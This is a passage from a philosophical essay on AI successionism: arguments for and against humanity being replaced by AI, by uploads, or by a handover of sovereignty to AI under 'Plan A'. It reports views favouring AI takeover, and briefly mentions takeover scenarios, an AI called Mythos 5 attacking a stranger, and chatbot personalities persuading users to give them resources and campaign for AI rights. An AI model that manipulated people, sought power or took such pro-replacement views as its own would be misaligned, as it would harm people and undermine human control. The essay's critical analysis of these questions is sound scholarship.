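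Benatar supports the table with judgements that many people share. Most of us think it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer, but don't think couples must create happy children. Nobody grieves that Mars has no happy inhabitants. He would like humanity to die out by having no more children. He doesn't recommend killing anyone, because people who already exist have an interest in staying alive.

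Critics usually attack the right-hand column of Benatar's table. If the absence of pain can be good when there is nobody to enjoy it, the absence of pleasure could be bad when there is nobody to miss it. If neither matters without a person, both cells should be neutral, and a life with 1,000 units of pleasure and one of pain is much better than never existing. Roberts's account also explains why people should avoid creating miserable children but needn't create happy ones, without making every birth a harm. She considers it highly implausible that having a happy third child would have been wrong if the child made nobody worse off. Many people see the pinprick case as a reason to reject the table, though Benatar accepts the case's conclusion.

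### Dietrich's better machines

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, wants people to die out because of the harm they do. In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), he wrote that human activity could wipe out up to 20 per cent of living species within thirty years. He argues that people are also cruel to each other, and that evolution built some of the worst cruelty, including rape and child abuse, into human psychology. He doubts that education can remove it, so he proposes that people build "Homo sapiens 2.0", machines with our art, science and best moral theories but not our evolved vices, and then die out.

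Dietrich considers the objection that such rational machines would feel no awe and so would create no art or profound science. He replies that the unsolved problems of philosophy, such as consciousness, would be enough to make them wonder.

Dietrich's premises are weaker than he suggests. Nineteen years later, confirmed extinctions amount to far less than a fifth of all species, although the losses are serious and biologists have assessed only a small share of species. How much bad behaviour an evolved tendency produces can also change. The murder rate in much of western Europe is less than a tenth of what it was in the late Middle Ages, though human genes have hardly changed since. Other scientists strongly dispute the evolutionary account of rape he relies on.

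Even if Dietrich were right about the harm people cause, he would still have to show that nothing short of extinction could stop it. People could farm less land, protect more forest or have smaller families. And if engineers could build machines with far better morals than ours, the machines could presumably help people behave better.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Suppose a new technology would save 100 million people alive today but had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone suddenly and painlessly. With eight billion people in the world, that is 80 million expected deaths, so someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive could accept the gamble. Under Bostrom's timing model, much larger risks can be worth taking in return for much longer lives. Roberts's account doesn't by itself rule out the gamble, though it leaves room for other objections, such as that nobody asked the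 people who might die.

By the utilitarian calculation, the gamble also means more than a quadrillion fewer expected births, a loss that no benefit to people now alive is likely to match. But by the same calculation, lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten million is worth 13 billion births, more than the number of people alive. Roberts warns that people who follow such reasoning could have to make everyone's life far worse for a tiny chance that humanity lasts forever.

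For someone who accepts Frick's proposal, the 1 per cent risk of extinction outweighs the gain only if humanity's survival is worth more than two billion lives, because the technology would save 20 million more people than it would be expected to kill. The idea of final value doesn't specify how much survival is worth. Scheffler's argument gives little further reason to avoid a sudden end, unless people knew about the gamble and lost heart while they waited.

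Benatar opposes killing, but if every birth is a harm, extinction would prevent 130 million harms a year. To reject the gamble, he needs a firm rule against killing people without their consent, because adding up the harms would favour taking it. Dietrich has a reason to reject the gamble until his machines exist, because sudden extinction before then would destroy the art and science he wants them to inherit.

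## Would machine successors make up for the loss of humanity?

Dietrich wants people to die out only once they have built something better. Other successionists agree that extinction needn't be a loss if good enough machines take over, though many of them think more highly of people than he does. They usually reason that the world is valuable because of the minds in it and what those minds experience or achieve. Machines could have richer experiences than people, achieve more and exist in far greater numbers. They conclude that a world of machines could be better than a world of people, and that preferring people just because they are human is prejudice.

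### Shiller's case for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives a careful version of this argument. He assumes people will be able to build minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to fall in love. He also assumes the builders can fairly easily leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and insatiable desires. Evolution gave us traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, and designers could do better.

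Shiller also argues that if we have a reason not to make the future worse, we have a similar reason to make it better when this requires little sacrifice from us. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain to ourselves, even though the people living in the ruined climate would not have existed under a different policy, which would have changed who met whom and therefore who was born. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial people might use them more efficiently. If the resources that keep one person alive could support five artificial people, each with a life twice as good, replacement would bring ten times as much wellbeing. He concludes that once such lives are possible, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race".

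He rules out force and suicide, and he wouldn't bar anyone from having children. Instead, each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls this the "good and decent thing" to do but leaves open whether it is a duty.

Voluntary replacement would need almost everyone to take part. If 99 per cent of people stopped having children and the other 1 per cent grew in number by 1 per cent a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 460 years. Shiller's argument also does not justify a violent takeover.

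One objection is that imperfections give human lives depth. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial people whichever imperfections improved their lives, and that humans would be very lucky to have exactly the right amount of misery already. Nobody feels fortunate to be susceptible to cancer, for example. Another objection is that we should improve people rather than replace them. Shiller answers that starting from scratch would probably be easier, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

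He also considers the objection that the world would be less diverse without people. He says artificial beings could vary far more than we do, and a few small human communities could remain to add to that diversity. This concession weakens his case for extinction, because if people kept a thousandth of the Earth's resources, the machines would still have 99.9 per cent. Shiller's premises therefore support giving machines most of the resources much better than they support human extinction.

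Shiller's principle about the future is also open to dispute. On Roberts's view, an artificial person whom nobody builds has lost nothing, so keeping the human race going wouldn't wrong anyone. Shiller thinks it would be extreme to deny that we owe much to future generations. But people can accept a duty to leave their descendants a decent world without accepting a duty to have the best possible descendants.

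### Who wants successors?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial, error and reward), is less cautious than Shiller. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports his view that the "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should not resist it, even though the machines may "displace us from existence".

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, made the movement's best-known accusation when he called Elon Musk a "speciesist". The physicist Max Tegmark describes their argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page said that digital life was the next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. When Musk worried about humanity, Page accused him of treating some forms of life as inferior because they are based on silicon. Musk says the disagreement led him to found OpenAI as a counterweight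 to Google. Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future", and that it should be a crime to try to build AI that could overpower us and has its own self-interest by design.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants a "worthy successor" to take over from humanity, meaning an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and asks why people should insist on carrying the flame if AI could spread it much further. According to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025), about 100 people met to discuss the idea at a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge.

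The journalist Sigal Samuel attended another of Faggella's symposia, in New York in September 2025, and wrote about it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and of think tanks that help shape American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with people and then direct its own evolution, and ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with nobody making it through, because AI learns from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in a sense.

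Samuel concludes that successionism is becoming highly influential. Her report shows that people in influential organisations take it seriously, but the symposium was by invitation, and not everyone who attended was a believer, as Carson's presence shows. Some of the guests were transhumanists who hope that an altered humanity will continue. Samuel also cites Sam Altman's message to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", but this is a boast about speed and isn't evidence of whom Altman wants to inherit the Earth.

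Landymore's headline, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, goes further than Samuel does. His article draws on an essay by David A. Price, who calls the technology figures in this camp "cheerful apocalyptics". Despite the word "secretly" in the headline, Sutton and Faggella, at least, are open about their views.

Musk's position is less clear. Arena's *The Silicon Man* reproduces a post from August 2014 in which Musk hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (a boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system), but called this increasingly probable. In April 2025 he repeated the prediction without saying he hoped it was wrong. *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, an article in the newsletter Oligarch Watch, interpreted the later post as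 Musk all but saying that humanity's purpose is to produce the AI that replaces it, although the post itself only makes a prediction.

In an October 2026 post, Musk said that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond the Earth, though he still had concerns about safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). On 1 December, in an interview with Tablet magazine that the Chinese site Huxiu translated, he said that people might be only a bootloader but that he was still on humanity's side. He expects machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and his ideal is a superintelligence that watches over people. If the interview reflects what he meant in the October post, Musk expects machines to do most of the thinking and could call that a success, but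 he still wants people to be there.

### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious. He calls it "a Disneyland without children". If Faggella's flame is consciousness, a successor like this would not preserve it.

Some successionists might answer that achievements are valuable even if nobody experiences them. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, tests this claim by imagining programs like AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go better than any person. These programs make ever greater advances in science and culture, but no conscious being is there to notice. He also asks how many of us would accept extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even if we wrote an ambitious novel in that time, if nobody, including us, would ever consciously read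 it. Erler thinks few people would, and achievements that nobody experiences do seem a poor replacement for a civilisation.

Shiller expects machines to be conscious because engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do. If they could put artificial neurons together in the right structure, the result should behave as we do and for similar reasons. Most of us believe that other animals have experiences on the same grounds. But today's AI systems aren't copies of brains, so their behaviour may resemble ours for different reasons.

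Questioning the machines doesn't provide good evidence of whether they are conscious, either. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test that includes questions about reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and swapping bodies, because they expected a being without consciousness to struggle with such ideas. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. Those models are trained on a great deal of human writing about souls and ghosts. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, adds that AI companies often instruct their chatbots to deny being conscious, while chatbot personalities that claim to be conscious attract users who want to protect them.

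The case for succession can survive uncertainty about whether machines would be conscious. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the machines were conscious, and a conscious machine civilisation would be a hundred times as good as ours, replacement would be ten times as good on average. But people could also wait and try to find out whether the machines are conscious.

Suppose civilisation can last another billion years, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the machines are conscious. Replacing people now would carry a 10 per cent chance of leaving a civilisation in which no one is conscious. If people instead spent a thousand years finding out whether the machines are conscious, they would give up a millionth of the machine future. Waiting is the better choice unless a year of machine civilisation is worth more than about 110,000 years of human civilisation.

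The case for waiting is much weaker if waiting is dangerous. With a 1 per cent chance that people die out during those thousand years and leave no successors, waiting is better only if a year of machine life is worth less than about 11 years of human life. Waiting would also gain much less if research could never settle the question. Successionists who expect machine lives to be vastly better than ours can therefore still argue for hurrying, but their case depends on multiplying a small difference in risk by an enormous and unproven difference in value.

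### What would the machines inherit?

Conscious machines could still be miserable, or they could be happy but care about nothing that people value. The researcher at the New York symposium thought that training on human writing would carry our spirit forward. That training gives machines a lot of knowledge about us, but they could know all of our literature without caring whether any of it survives. Mythos 5 had that knowledge too, and it still attacked a stranger.

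Taking over by force would prove only that a machine was powerful. Erler thinks a rogue superintelligence is unlikely to be a satisfactory heir, because the standard scenarios involve a system that probably isn't conscious and pursues its goal in a perverse way. In an example he borrows, an AI gives everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. Lavazza and Vilaça are more hopeful, and suggest that even a machine that wiped us out would preserve much of what people have been and done, since people created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but still had both good and bad descendants.

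Faggella wants to choose the successor more carefully, but people may not be able to recognise a worthy one. He hopes it will create forms of moral value that we can't imagine. We can hardly check for those, and a merely very persuasive machine might look just as worthy. Kulveit points out that some personalities of the GPT-4o chatbot have already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. He warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy.

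A more modest successionism would start from machines that people already know well. A comment on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* calls it crazy to replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, a chatbot from 2024, if only because such a system couldn't sustain itself. But the commenter can imagine people one day finding a much later Claude so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that replacement appeals to them. Long acquaintance would be better evidence than a symposium, though people would still see only how the machine behaved while they were around to watch it.

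Kulveit accuses successionists of switching between two claims. One is that some form of succession might eventually be good, which many of their opponents could accept. The other is that the succession we will get if nobody prevents it would be good. Shiller's argument applies only to the first claim, because he assumes that people design their successors and choose to make way for them.

### Would they be our children?

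Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and Sutton also compares AI to children. Kulveit quotes Sutton as saying that people guide and teach their children, "but ultimately, they grow into their own beings", and that AI will be no different.

The comparison with children has some force. Parents know that they will die and that their children will live differently, and most take comfort in knowing that someone will carry on. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making artificial beings could give our lives more meaning, partly because they could belong to the afterlife that Scheffler describes. If Danaher is right, the last human generation in Shiller's gradual replacement might not despair.

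But parents don't expect their children to kill them. In many countries a murderer can't legally inherit from the victim, and a machine that killed everyone to get the Earth would have no better claim to it. Parents also have good reasons to trust a child. Babies usually develop the same capacity for affection that their parents have, and they spend years too small to do much harm. Parents control their children at first and give them more freedom as they show they can handle it. So if AI systems are like children, people ought to supervise them closely for a long time, which isn't what Sutton has in mind.

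Unlike ordinary children, machine successors would end the family line. Kulveit notes that most people want their own children to inherit the future, and succession could disinherit those children in favour of machines built by a few companies. The comparison with children fits best where people have chosen gradual replacement, have come to love the machines and lose nothing they need, and it fits a takeover very badly.

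### Is it a prejudice to prefer people?

Page borrowed the word "speciesist" from the debate about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word well known in the 1970s by arguing that ignoring an animal's pain because of its species is as wrong as ignoring a person's pain because of their race. Likewise, if a machine can suffer, the fact that it runs on silicon is no reason to ignore its suffering.

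People can accept all of that and still reject successionism. Singer's principle applies to beings that exist, so people don't ignore anyone's interests by not building the successors. The charge of speciesism would be much more serious once billions of conscious machines existed, because it would then be wrong to wipe them out or enslave them merely for not being human. But the principle doesn't require anyone to build such machines and make way for them.

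Faggella asked his audience to stop tying their moral hopes to "23 chromosomes" and to ask "the cosmic questions" instead. Samuel answers in Vox that nothing is valuable from the point of view of the cosmos, because things are always valuable to someone, "and we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to the claim that the universe would prefer machines. But it doesn't show whether to favor people or machines once both exist, because conscious machines would presumably be valuable to themselves.

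Samuel wants a new humanism that would help people decide which changes to humanity to welcome. She doesn't want to defend humanity exactly as it is, since people have always been changed by what they make, including farmed food, which altered our jaws, and now algorithms, which affect our attention. But a person can be open to such changes and still want human descendants. Even if people had reached the limit of their abilities, most probably wouldn't want their families to die out while AI flourished.

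Attachment to humanity may work like attachment to a family. A mother who rescues her own child from a fire before two strangers does so because of her special relationship with the child, not because she believes the strangers matter less. Many people feel something similar about their language or their home town, and want it to survive even though others are just as good.

Shiller would reply that racists also appeal to attachment. He warns that our fondness for our own species belongs with well-known biases in favour of our own sex, race or subculture. The family comparison suggests a limit on what attachment can justify. Parents may spend their money on their own children, but they may not steal food from the neighbours' children. By that standard, people may keep humanity going, but not by keeping conscious machines in misery. It is less clear how much of the Earth people could fairly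 keep if machines needed the same resources and could live better on them, though people could fairly keep some of it.

### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça don't want machines to replace people who could otherwise survive. They believe humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent extinction. But if irreversible climate change or an incurable virus were slowly making the Earth uninhabitable, they think people should prepare artificial heirs to preserve some of what would otherwise disappear.

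Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to imitate her daughter if the girl dies. The successors would be humanoid robots that learned a particular person's voice, habits, tastes and affections by observation, and received that person's memories as stories, pictures and sounds. Other robots could carry general human knowledge instead. Since people probably couldn't build billions of them, somebody would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça would rather entrust these choices to an algorithm than to ordinary politics.

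They admit that the robots probably wouldn't be conscious as we are, but think the robots would keep part of the world's value. The robots could behave morally, for example by accepting harm to help another. They might also try to restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms towards beings like us. If the Earth is the only place in the universe with conscious life, success could make the universe's loss of value temporary instead of permanent. Creating life from chemicals would be extraordinarily hard, though, since nobody has yet done it.

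In his commentary, Erler objects that this plan accepts extinction too readily, and that the money and effort might do more good if spent on survival. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of artificial successors might be able to stop a rogue superintelligence, but Erler replies that machines able to do that could presumably save humans too, making successors unnecessary. He grants that it would be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst. His main doubt is whether unconscious robots would be worth having, and he thinks the case for conscious ones would be much stronger.

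Another commentator, Walter Glannon, asked whether creating successor beings could produce any value. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that they propose giving an AI system human-like knowledge and dispositions, not uploading anyone's mind. In their reply to Erler, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) still think the successors would be worth creating, but not as a way to hasten our extinction on the grounds that we are imperfect.

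Building robots as insurance against human extinction could also make extinction more likely, because machines that can run a world without us have less reason to keep us alive. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that people die out from other causes, and that the robots would then preserve half the value of humanity's future. Having them ready is worth 0.5 per cent of that value. If building them raised the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, and the machines that killed us preserved nothing, the expected loss would exceed the benefit. Archives of human knowledge and designs for successors would carry less risk than a working population of robots, but someone would have to survive to build from them.

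### Why the view spreads

Kulveit argues that people find successionism attractive because it relieves several kinds of discomfort at once. People who build AI generally know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they want to think of themselves as good. Becoming obsolete is a sad thought, and extinction is a dreadful one. People also like to be on the winning side, and centuries of experience have taught them that technology usually makes life better. If they believe that machines are our rightful heirs, they can see the builders as heroes, feel that they are on the winning side and expect a good future.

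Kulveit lists existing ideas that successionism could draw on: contempt for human cruelty, the struggle against racism, the idea of machines as children, supposed laws of history, and the admiration for strength that marked Italian Futurism, an artistic movement with close ties to fascism. He thinks people keep recombining ideas like these, and that the combinations that ease the discomfort spread whether or not they are true. Successionism is one such combination, but more people in AI tell themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI first.

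This is a plausible story, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to support it, and some successionists may never have felt the discomfort he describes. Even if he is right about their motives, their view of machines could still be correct. Someone who dislikes the smell of tobacco may be too quick to believe that smoking causes cancer, but the belief is still true. Pessimists may likewise enjoy feeling that they have seen a danger everyone else has missed, but that doesn't affect how dangerous AI is. Kulveit calls successionist ideologies "false and dangerous", but he puts his arguments for that in an appendix and says that the main essay isn't about whether they are true.

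Such an explanation can still affect how much weight to give other people's agreement. If AI researchers would find successionism comforting whether or not it was true, the applause at Faggella's symposium is very weak evidence for it, though their comfort is no evidence against Shiller's premises.

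## Could people survive by merging with machines or living under their care?

Some people hope to avoid both extinction and obsolescence by becoming machines themselves. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) writes that Sam Altman argues people can survive the arrival of superintelligence only if they "merge" with machines. Others would stay as they are and let superintelligent machines look after them.

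### Moving a mind into a machine

In *Mind Children*, Moravec described transferring a mind to a computer as a surgical operation. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull and scans a thin layer of the brain. A computer simulates that layer, and the patient presses a button to switch between the simulation and the living tissue. When the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the mind runs on the computer, and the surgeon connects it to a new body.

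In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil predicts a gentler transition, in which microscopic robots link people's brains to computers during the 2030s and the artificial part eventually does most of the thinking. He points out that the body already replaces most of its material without anyone feeling that they have died. Even in neurons, most of which last a lifetime, the molecules are replaced.

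A clinic might instead scan the entire brain at once and run a copy of it, which is what people usually mean by uploading. Brain mapping is still a long way from making this possible for humans. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what each neuron does.

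### The original and the copy

Suppose a clinic scans Anna's brain without harming it and runs a copy of it in software. The copy remembers Anna's childhood, loves her husband and feels certain that it is Anna. Anna goes home. A week later she dies of a heart attack, while the copy keeps running. Did Anna survive?

If a person is a living body, she didn't. The copy is somebody new who happens to have her memories.

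If a person continues wherever her memories and character continue, the copy has as good a claim to be Anna as the woman who went home. But they can't both be Anna, because then they would be the same person, and only one of them is dead. Some philosophers add a rule that a person survives only if exactly one later being continues her mental life. Under that rule, Anna stopped existing when the copy started, although the woman who went home noticed only a headache. The rule also implies that Anna would have survived as the copy if the clinic had killed the woman in the chair, which is hard to believe.

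Parfit thought the question needn't have an answer. He argued in *Reasons and Persons* that what matters in survival is that somebody in the future has the right connections to us through memory, intention and character, whether or not that person is us. A copy has those connections, so he considered dying while a copy lives on to be about as good as ordinary survival, though this might not comfort Anna much during her heart attack.

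Moravec believed that a person is a pattern and can survive the loss of the body. This is easier to accept if a surgeon gradually replaces Anna's brain with machinery, because two Annas never exist at the same time. But the surgeon could keep the removed tissue alive and reassemble it in another body. There would then be two Annas, and the one with the original brain would have a strong claim to be the real one.

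If everyone went through such an operation and no human bodies remained, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct on any of these views. On the body view, everyone would also have died, and machines with human memories would have taken their place. If identity follows memory and character, all eight billion people would still be alive, provided the machines were conscious. On Parfit's view, there would be little to regret even if nobody had strictly survived. Asking the machines wouldn't settle whether people had survived, because every copy would remember being human and report that the operation had worked.

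The uncertainty matters less to people who are about to die. A patient with a week to live risks only that week if she lets a clinic destroy her brain to copy it, but a healthy 30-year-old risks about fifty years.

### A quarrel over which successor

Torres objects that many people who fear an AI takeover also want something to replace our species. Successionists would let machines built from scratch take over, while these people would rather be the successors themselves, as enhanced or uploaded "posthumans". Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and thinks press coverage of successionism hides how widespread the second group's view is.

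As evidence, Torres reports that Altman has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, by Mudd, also mentions that Altman has talked about uploading his brain to the cloud. Amodei has written that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though he says such minds carry risks. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, wondering whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways".

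These remarks show an interest in becoming posthuman, but none of them is a demand that unaltered people die out. Torres accepts that someone can want the first without the second, and calls this the coexistence view. Its defenders can say that voluntary change isn't replacement, because people who choose to upload take nothing from neighbours who decline.

Torres thinks coexistence wouldn't last, because unaltered people would be useless to posthumans with vastly larger minds and would use land and energy that the posthumans could put to other purposes. This argument is hasty, because people often look after relatives who are of no economic use to them. Many posthumans would have unaltered parents or children, and supporting them might take only a small share of a rich civilisation's resources.

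But the people who declined would depend on that goodwill, and they could lose their political power quickly. If 1 per cent of the world's eight billion people uploaded, and every upload made one copy of itself a year, the 80 million uploads would become more than ten billion in seven years. If each copy had a vote, the uploads could outvote everyone else on Earth.

Economic pressure could also make the choice less free. A legal right to refuse a brain implant wouldn't help people much if no employer hired anyone without one. For the change to be voluntary, people who declined would need a secure income, somewhere to live and political rights that didn't weaken as those who accepted grew in number. If they had all that and their descendants still chose to upload, the species might disappear over several centuries without anyone having wronged them. On Frick's view, whether this would be a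 loss depends on whether the uploads counted as a continuation of humanity.

### Plan A

Living under the care of machines doesn't require anyone to change their body. *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises Scott Alexander's distinction between successionism and "handoverism". Successionists want AI to rule even at people's expense, while handoverists put people's interests first but think aligned AI might serve those interests best if it were in control. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and describes five versions of it. In the most far-reaching, once people were convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

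The best-developed proposal, "Plan A", is more cautious. AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Some of the scenario's six authors also worked on "AI 2027", the story that Pinker mocked. In its July 2026 launch post, AI Futures Project called Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of".

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) says that the two governments would find about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. They would raise the permitted level of AI together, then pause in the mid-2030s once AI roughly matched the most brilliant people. Billions of these systems would spend years working on the alignment problem in heavily guarded data centres, while other AI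 systems and people monitored them.

In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, but everyone receives a "citizen's dividend" tied to the growth in computing power. Adjusted for falling prices, it rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

Around 2040, once people are very sure the AI is aligned, they give it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. A president would still make everyday decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to fire them for a leader attempting a coup.

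Alexander opposes waiting much longer because he thinks the agreement wouldn't last. Arms treaties often break down within a few decades. A government that had hidden the remaining 1.5 per cent of chips might use them to build a dangerous AI in a little over ten years, and better hardware would eventually let many others do the same. He sees less need to hurry after the handover, and would let the AI in charge take until 2100 to make sure that superintelligence was safe if it wanted that long.

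Whether Plan A amounts to disempowerment depends on whether people could take the sovereignty layer back. If a president could do it in an afternoon, the AI's refusal to fire the missiles would protect nobody. But if it were impossible, people would have permanently lost control of some of the most important decisions a state makes, however well the AI behaved. A slower procedure might avoid both problems. For example, voters could reclaim the missiles by passing two referendums five years apart, which would be too slow for a coup. This would still depend on the AI respecting the result while it controlled the weapons.

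### Comfort without self-government

In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) objects to such plans, complaining that even the hopeful futures turn people into comfortable residents of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. A man at a leading AI company had told her that people would end up ruled by an AI they could only hope was benevolent. He didn't want this, but he preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a future, at what point most of humanity would have consented to it, and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

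Plan A partly addresses the question about democracy, because people would still decide policy. It also sets aside years for research into whether the AI is trustworthy, though AI systems would do most of that research. It is weakest on consent, because the United States and China would make the agreement, and Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

In 1861, John Stuart Mill asked what would be wrong with an all-wise despot. He thought such a ruler would need "superhuman mental activity", and that the people would become passive because nothing they thought about public affairs would make any difference. Mill used this as an argument for representative government, but it also applies to a benevolent AI, even one that never makes a mistake.

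Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) deals with the related problem of what people would do all day in a "solved world", where technology can do everything better than they can. Losing paid work would be the easier part, since many retired people live well without it. But hobbies and chores could lose their point as well. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge straight into their brain. Parents might even find that a robot was better at bringing up their children.

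Bostrom thinks people could still enjoy pleasure, beauty and friendship, and could set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as mountaineers do when they climb a peak instead of taking a helicopter. Some purposes would also depend on a particular person. If a girl wants her father to watch her school play, even a better-informed robot can't take his place. Bostrom accepts that people might have less purpose than they do now, but he thinks other good things could outweigh the loss.

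This answers the fear of boredom fairly convincingly, but Teslo is worried about power. A mountaineer may have plenty of purpose and still have no say in how the country is run. People in a solved world could likewise lead interesting lives without having any control over its future.

Many Americans seem to share her worry. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Of those polled, 65 per cent opposed a world without work, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 per cent rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. Few people have thought much about such a world, so their answers could change, and a milder arrangement like Plan A might be more popular. But the results cast doubt on the assumption that the public would agree to a handover. They also show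 that *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) exaggerates when it puts the number of people who don't want AI to take over at approximately all 8.3 billion.

The idea has more support among people who work on AI. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of AI safety people outside the companies favour some form of handover, and that support is stronger among the companies' key staff. Teslo's estimate is a rough guess, since she had only recently arrived and was relying on conversations.

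In late November 2026 Amodei denied that he or Anthropic supports a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replies that Amodei's writing suggests otherwise, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that a handover would be unpopular but have nothing better to offer. He thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last.

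### AI as a permanent tool

Humanists want people to stay in charge permanently. Brad Carson, the former congressman who was outnumbered at Faggella's symposium, wants AI to remain a tool. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, set up a team in November 2025 to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that works within set limits and always in the service of people. One of his examples is a medical system that could diagnose illnesses better than any doctor without being free to act on its own outside medicine.

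A narrow medical system would be much easier to control than a general one. But keeping AI under human direction doesn't settle which humans would direct it. The AI Futures Project warns that if companies manage to align their systems, a tiny group or even one person might command the world's only superintelligences. A perfectly obedient AI would serve a dictator as readily as a parliament, so Plan A gives the missiles to an AI that can refuse orders.

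Humanists can answer that people already have ways to divide dangerous powers. Legislatures control the money for armies, courts can overrule ministers, and some weapons need two people to launch them. These arrangements sometimes fail, but people can see how they failed and repair them. People would find it harder to keep meaningful control over an AI whose judgment was always better than theirs. A minister who approved every recommendation because the AI had never been wrong would be in charge only formally.

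People could change in some ways and still stay in charge. A humanist of the kind Samuel proposes would accept some changes to humanity and reject others, and so would need a way to tell them apart. Anna's case suggests one. If she had a stroke and an implant restored her speech, she would still have her body, her family and her vote, and almost everyone would agree that she had survived. But destroying her brain to run a copy counts as survival only on some theories of what a person is. A humanist could welcome the implant, leave the copying to people who were dying anyway, and oppose any change that made people lose their place in society if they refused it.

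In his open letter to Pinker, Alexander objected to a permanent ban on AI smarter than people. He wrote, in a passage that Torres quotes, that it would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He meant that without help from such AI, people might not survive other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and that even if they did, there are things they would never become able to do.

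Humanists can reverse the comparison. Children grow up by taking charge of their own lives, so people who left the final say to a wiser guardian would be more childlike than people who governed themselves with ordinary technology. Alexander could reply that adults also bind themselves, for example with constitutions that stop them from doing something terrible in a bad year. That is a fair defence of the sovereignty layer, as long as people can amend the constitution.

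The argument that a ban on superintelligence could lead humanity to an early grave is stronger, because even small yearly risks add up, but it counts mainly against a permanent ban. If other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, waiting a century would mean about a 10 per cent chance of dying out. A humanist who accepts that risk could still support a ban that lasted until scientists knew how to control superintelligence and most people wanted it. People could later lift such a ban, but they might not be able to reverse a handover to machines.
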